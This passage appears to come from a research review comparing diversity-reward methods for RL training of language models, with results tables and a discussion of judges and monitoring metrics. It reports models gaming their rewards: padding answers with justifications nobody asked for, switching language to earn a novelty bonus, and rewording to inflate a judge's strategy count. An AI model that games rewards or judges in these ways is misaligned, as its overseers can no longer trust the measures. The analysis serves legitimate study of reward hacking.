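The experiment used a single model size, and the reported checks against human labels cover the GPT-5.2 and Claude judges but not the Qwen judge. A more accurate training judge might be harder to exploit. The reward was also weak, since the rewarded count hardly rose above GRPO's even as measured by the training judge.

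### Four reports of success

Other groups report that diversity rewards work. Their methods include DARLING (Li and colleagues), uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning (Hu and colleagues, *Rewarding the Rare*), Poly-EPO (Orney and colleagues), and VEPO, which adds effective entropy to GRPO's objective (Fu and colleagues).

| Method | What earns more reward | Evidence of diversity | Independent of the reward? |
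|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING | Good answers that a classifier considers different from the others | Distinct answers to open-ended prompts; pass@k in mathematics | The count is not; pass@k doesn't use the classifier |
| Uniqueness-aware RL | Correct solutions with a rare strategy, according to a judge | Pass@k; human methods covered on 20 problems | Yes |
| Poly-EPO | Sets that are accurate and contain many judged strategies | Strategy count; pass@k; spread of answers | The count on mathematics problems is not; the rest doesn't use the judge |
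| VEPO | Correct traces that the model rarely writes | Strategy groups from embeddings, in equal numbers of correct traces | Yes |

DARLING multiplies an answer's quality score by the share of other answers that its classifier marks as different. On NoveltyBench, a test with open-ended prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model gave 5.28 distinct answers per prompt before training, 2.08 after GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. The classifier that counted these answers and the one in the reward were trained on the same human labels, so they may share errors. Part of the gain depends on dropping a step in GRPO that divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. When Li and colleagues kept this step, training with their diversity reward gave only 3.35 distinct answers.

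In one example, DARLING training produces both real variety and possible padding. A user asks for the name of one shop that sells leather wallets, with no reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After training, it names three different shops in four answers, but each answer adds a justification that the user didn't want. The two answers that name the same shop give different reasons, which the researchers count as a meaningful difference.

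In mathematics, DARLING raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average pass@128 to 61.0%, compared with 53.4% for GRPO, but the researchers did not count the different strategies in the samples. They also tried rewarding four-word sequences that no other sample contained. Pass@1 fell slightly below GRPO's, and the model often earned the bonus by writing in another language or reflecting on how hard the problem was.

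Uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning divides each sample's advantage, its reward relative to the group, by a power of the number of samples that share its strategy. After this training, pass@k on AIME problems, averaged over k from 1 to 64, was 16.0%, compared with 11.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 13.1% before training. The human comparison described earlier, in which coverage rose on four of 20 problems and fell on none, is more direct evidence about strategy. However, it compared the trained model with the original model, not with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It also used all the correct solutions among 32 samples, so a more accurate model had more chances to show a rare method.

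Poly-EPO scores a set of samples by multiplying their average correctness by the number of distinct strategies divided by the number of samples. Four correct solutions that share one strategy score 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. If a failed attempt with a new strategy replaces one of them, the score rises to 0.75 × 2/4 = 0.375. This lets the model keep practising a strategy that hasn't yet succeeded, but a judge's mistake can also reward a wrong answer.

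During training, the number of strategies among Poly-EPO's correct samples rose steadily, while GRPO's fell after about 200 steps. The judge used in the reward also counted the strategies for both methods, and Orney and colleagues acknowledge that a model might exploit such a judge. Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20%, and its samples diverged earlier in their text, though an early difference in wording doesn't necessarily mean a different strategy.

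They also used a task where rewording an answer doesn't change the number of strategies counted. The model had to find a pair of numbers that satisfies an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7, and each different pair counted as a new strategy. Across this task and one on multiplication, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. But (1, 11) and (2, 17) both come from choosing x and computing y, so the equation task counts different answers as different strategies even when the method is the same.

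VEPO has the strongest evidence of the four. Its reward contains no judge or embedding, and in the matched comparison described earlier, the VEPO model used 0.37 more strategies per problem than the GRPO model. It also had a smaller share of traces in the largest group (0.61 against 0.68). These gains are surprising because effective entropy also rewards new wordings of an old strategy. The published comparison covers only GRPO, so it doesn't show whether VEPO preserved the original model's range. The comparison's confidence interval accounts for variation between problems but not between training runs.

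### What could explain the disagreement

Some of the disagreement comes from using different baselines or measures. A method can beat GRPO and still produce fewer strategies than the base model, as the equation version of DIVER did in its first 3B run. Pass@k can also rise while the strategy count falls, as happened with DIVER's text-overlap version.

Poly-EPO's rising strategy count is harder to reconcile with the failed judge rewards. The training judge may have overstated the rise, as it did for the smoothed reward. When Orney and colleagues tested a more conventional bonus for individual samples in small groups, the strategy count stayed roughly flat, so scoring whole sets may work better than adding a bonus to each sample. Their runs were also much longer, at roughly 800 steps. Their judge separated solutions by key steps, while the GPT-5.2 judge merged doubtful cases, so a model that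 produced more variants of fewer strategies could score higher with their judge and lower with GPT-5.2.

The type of task probably matters too. A model can easily name another shop, but switching to a less familiar proof can lead it to a wrong answer. A diversity reward may therefore produce real alternatives on open-ended prompts and mostly rewording in mathematics.

A direct test would apply all these methods to the same base model and have the same independent judge count the strategies in an equal number of correct samples from each trained model. The published comparisons of the four successful methods don't do this.

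### Keeping the monitor separate from the reward

The DIVER and judge-reward experiments support keeping the monitoring metric out of the reward. They show how a score can stop tracking strategies once training depends on it, though only for small models in mathematics. They don't test weaker pressure, such as choosing checkpoints by their diversity score. Even without exploitation, the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate diversity. With the noise from the earlier four-strategy example and 150 problems, the highest of 20 equally diverse checkpoints would score about 0.06 too high on average. Rescoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh samples removes this error, but it doesn't remove a preference for checkpoints whose style suits the judge.

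Developers can also encourage variety without scoring it. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on responses with three different strategies, and another on responses with one strategy in three formats. When each model wrote three solutions per problem, the first averaged 67.6% accuracy on OlympiadBench and the second 55.5%. The advantage was 11.7 percentage points on problems where the model could carry out the alternative strategies. Where it could not, the advantage was 3.5 points, which was not clearly different from zero. The experiment did not measure the number of strategies across independent samples, so it is still unknown whether this training prevents narrowing.

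Researchers have tested a second judge more directly. Its scores revealed the loss under the judge rewards, and in the DIVER experiment they showed that the large gap in the first judge's scores between the text-overlap version and GRPO was unreliable. A second judge from a different model family is preferable because related judges may share the preferences that training exploits, but the experiments don't establish how different the judges need to be.

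Comparing surface diversity with strategy counts can reveal the pattern seen in the DIVER runs, where the number of strategies fell but the rewarded metric did not. Splitting the change into the three parts above then shows how much of it came from variation within strategies. Nobody has yet tested the gap between the two measures as an alarm with a fixed threshold and a known rate of false alarms.

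Even an independent judge needs new checks as training changes the model's style. The human labels that support the GPT-5.2 judge cover solutions from base models, not from models trained against another judge. People could check whether the judge's verdicts still hold by labeling a few dozen pairs of solutions from the latest checkpoint without seeing how the judge grouped them.
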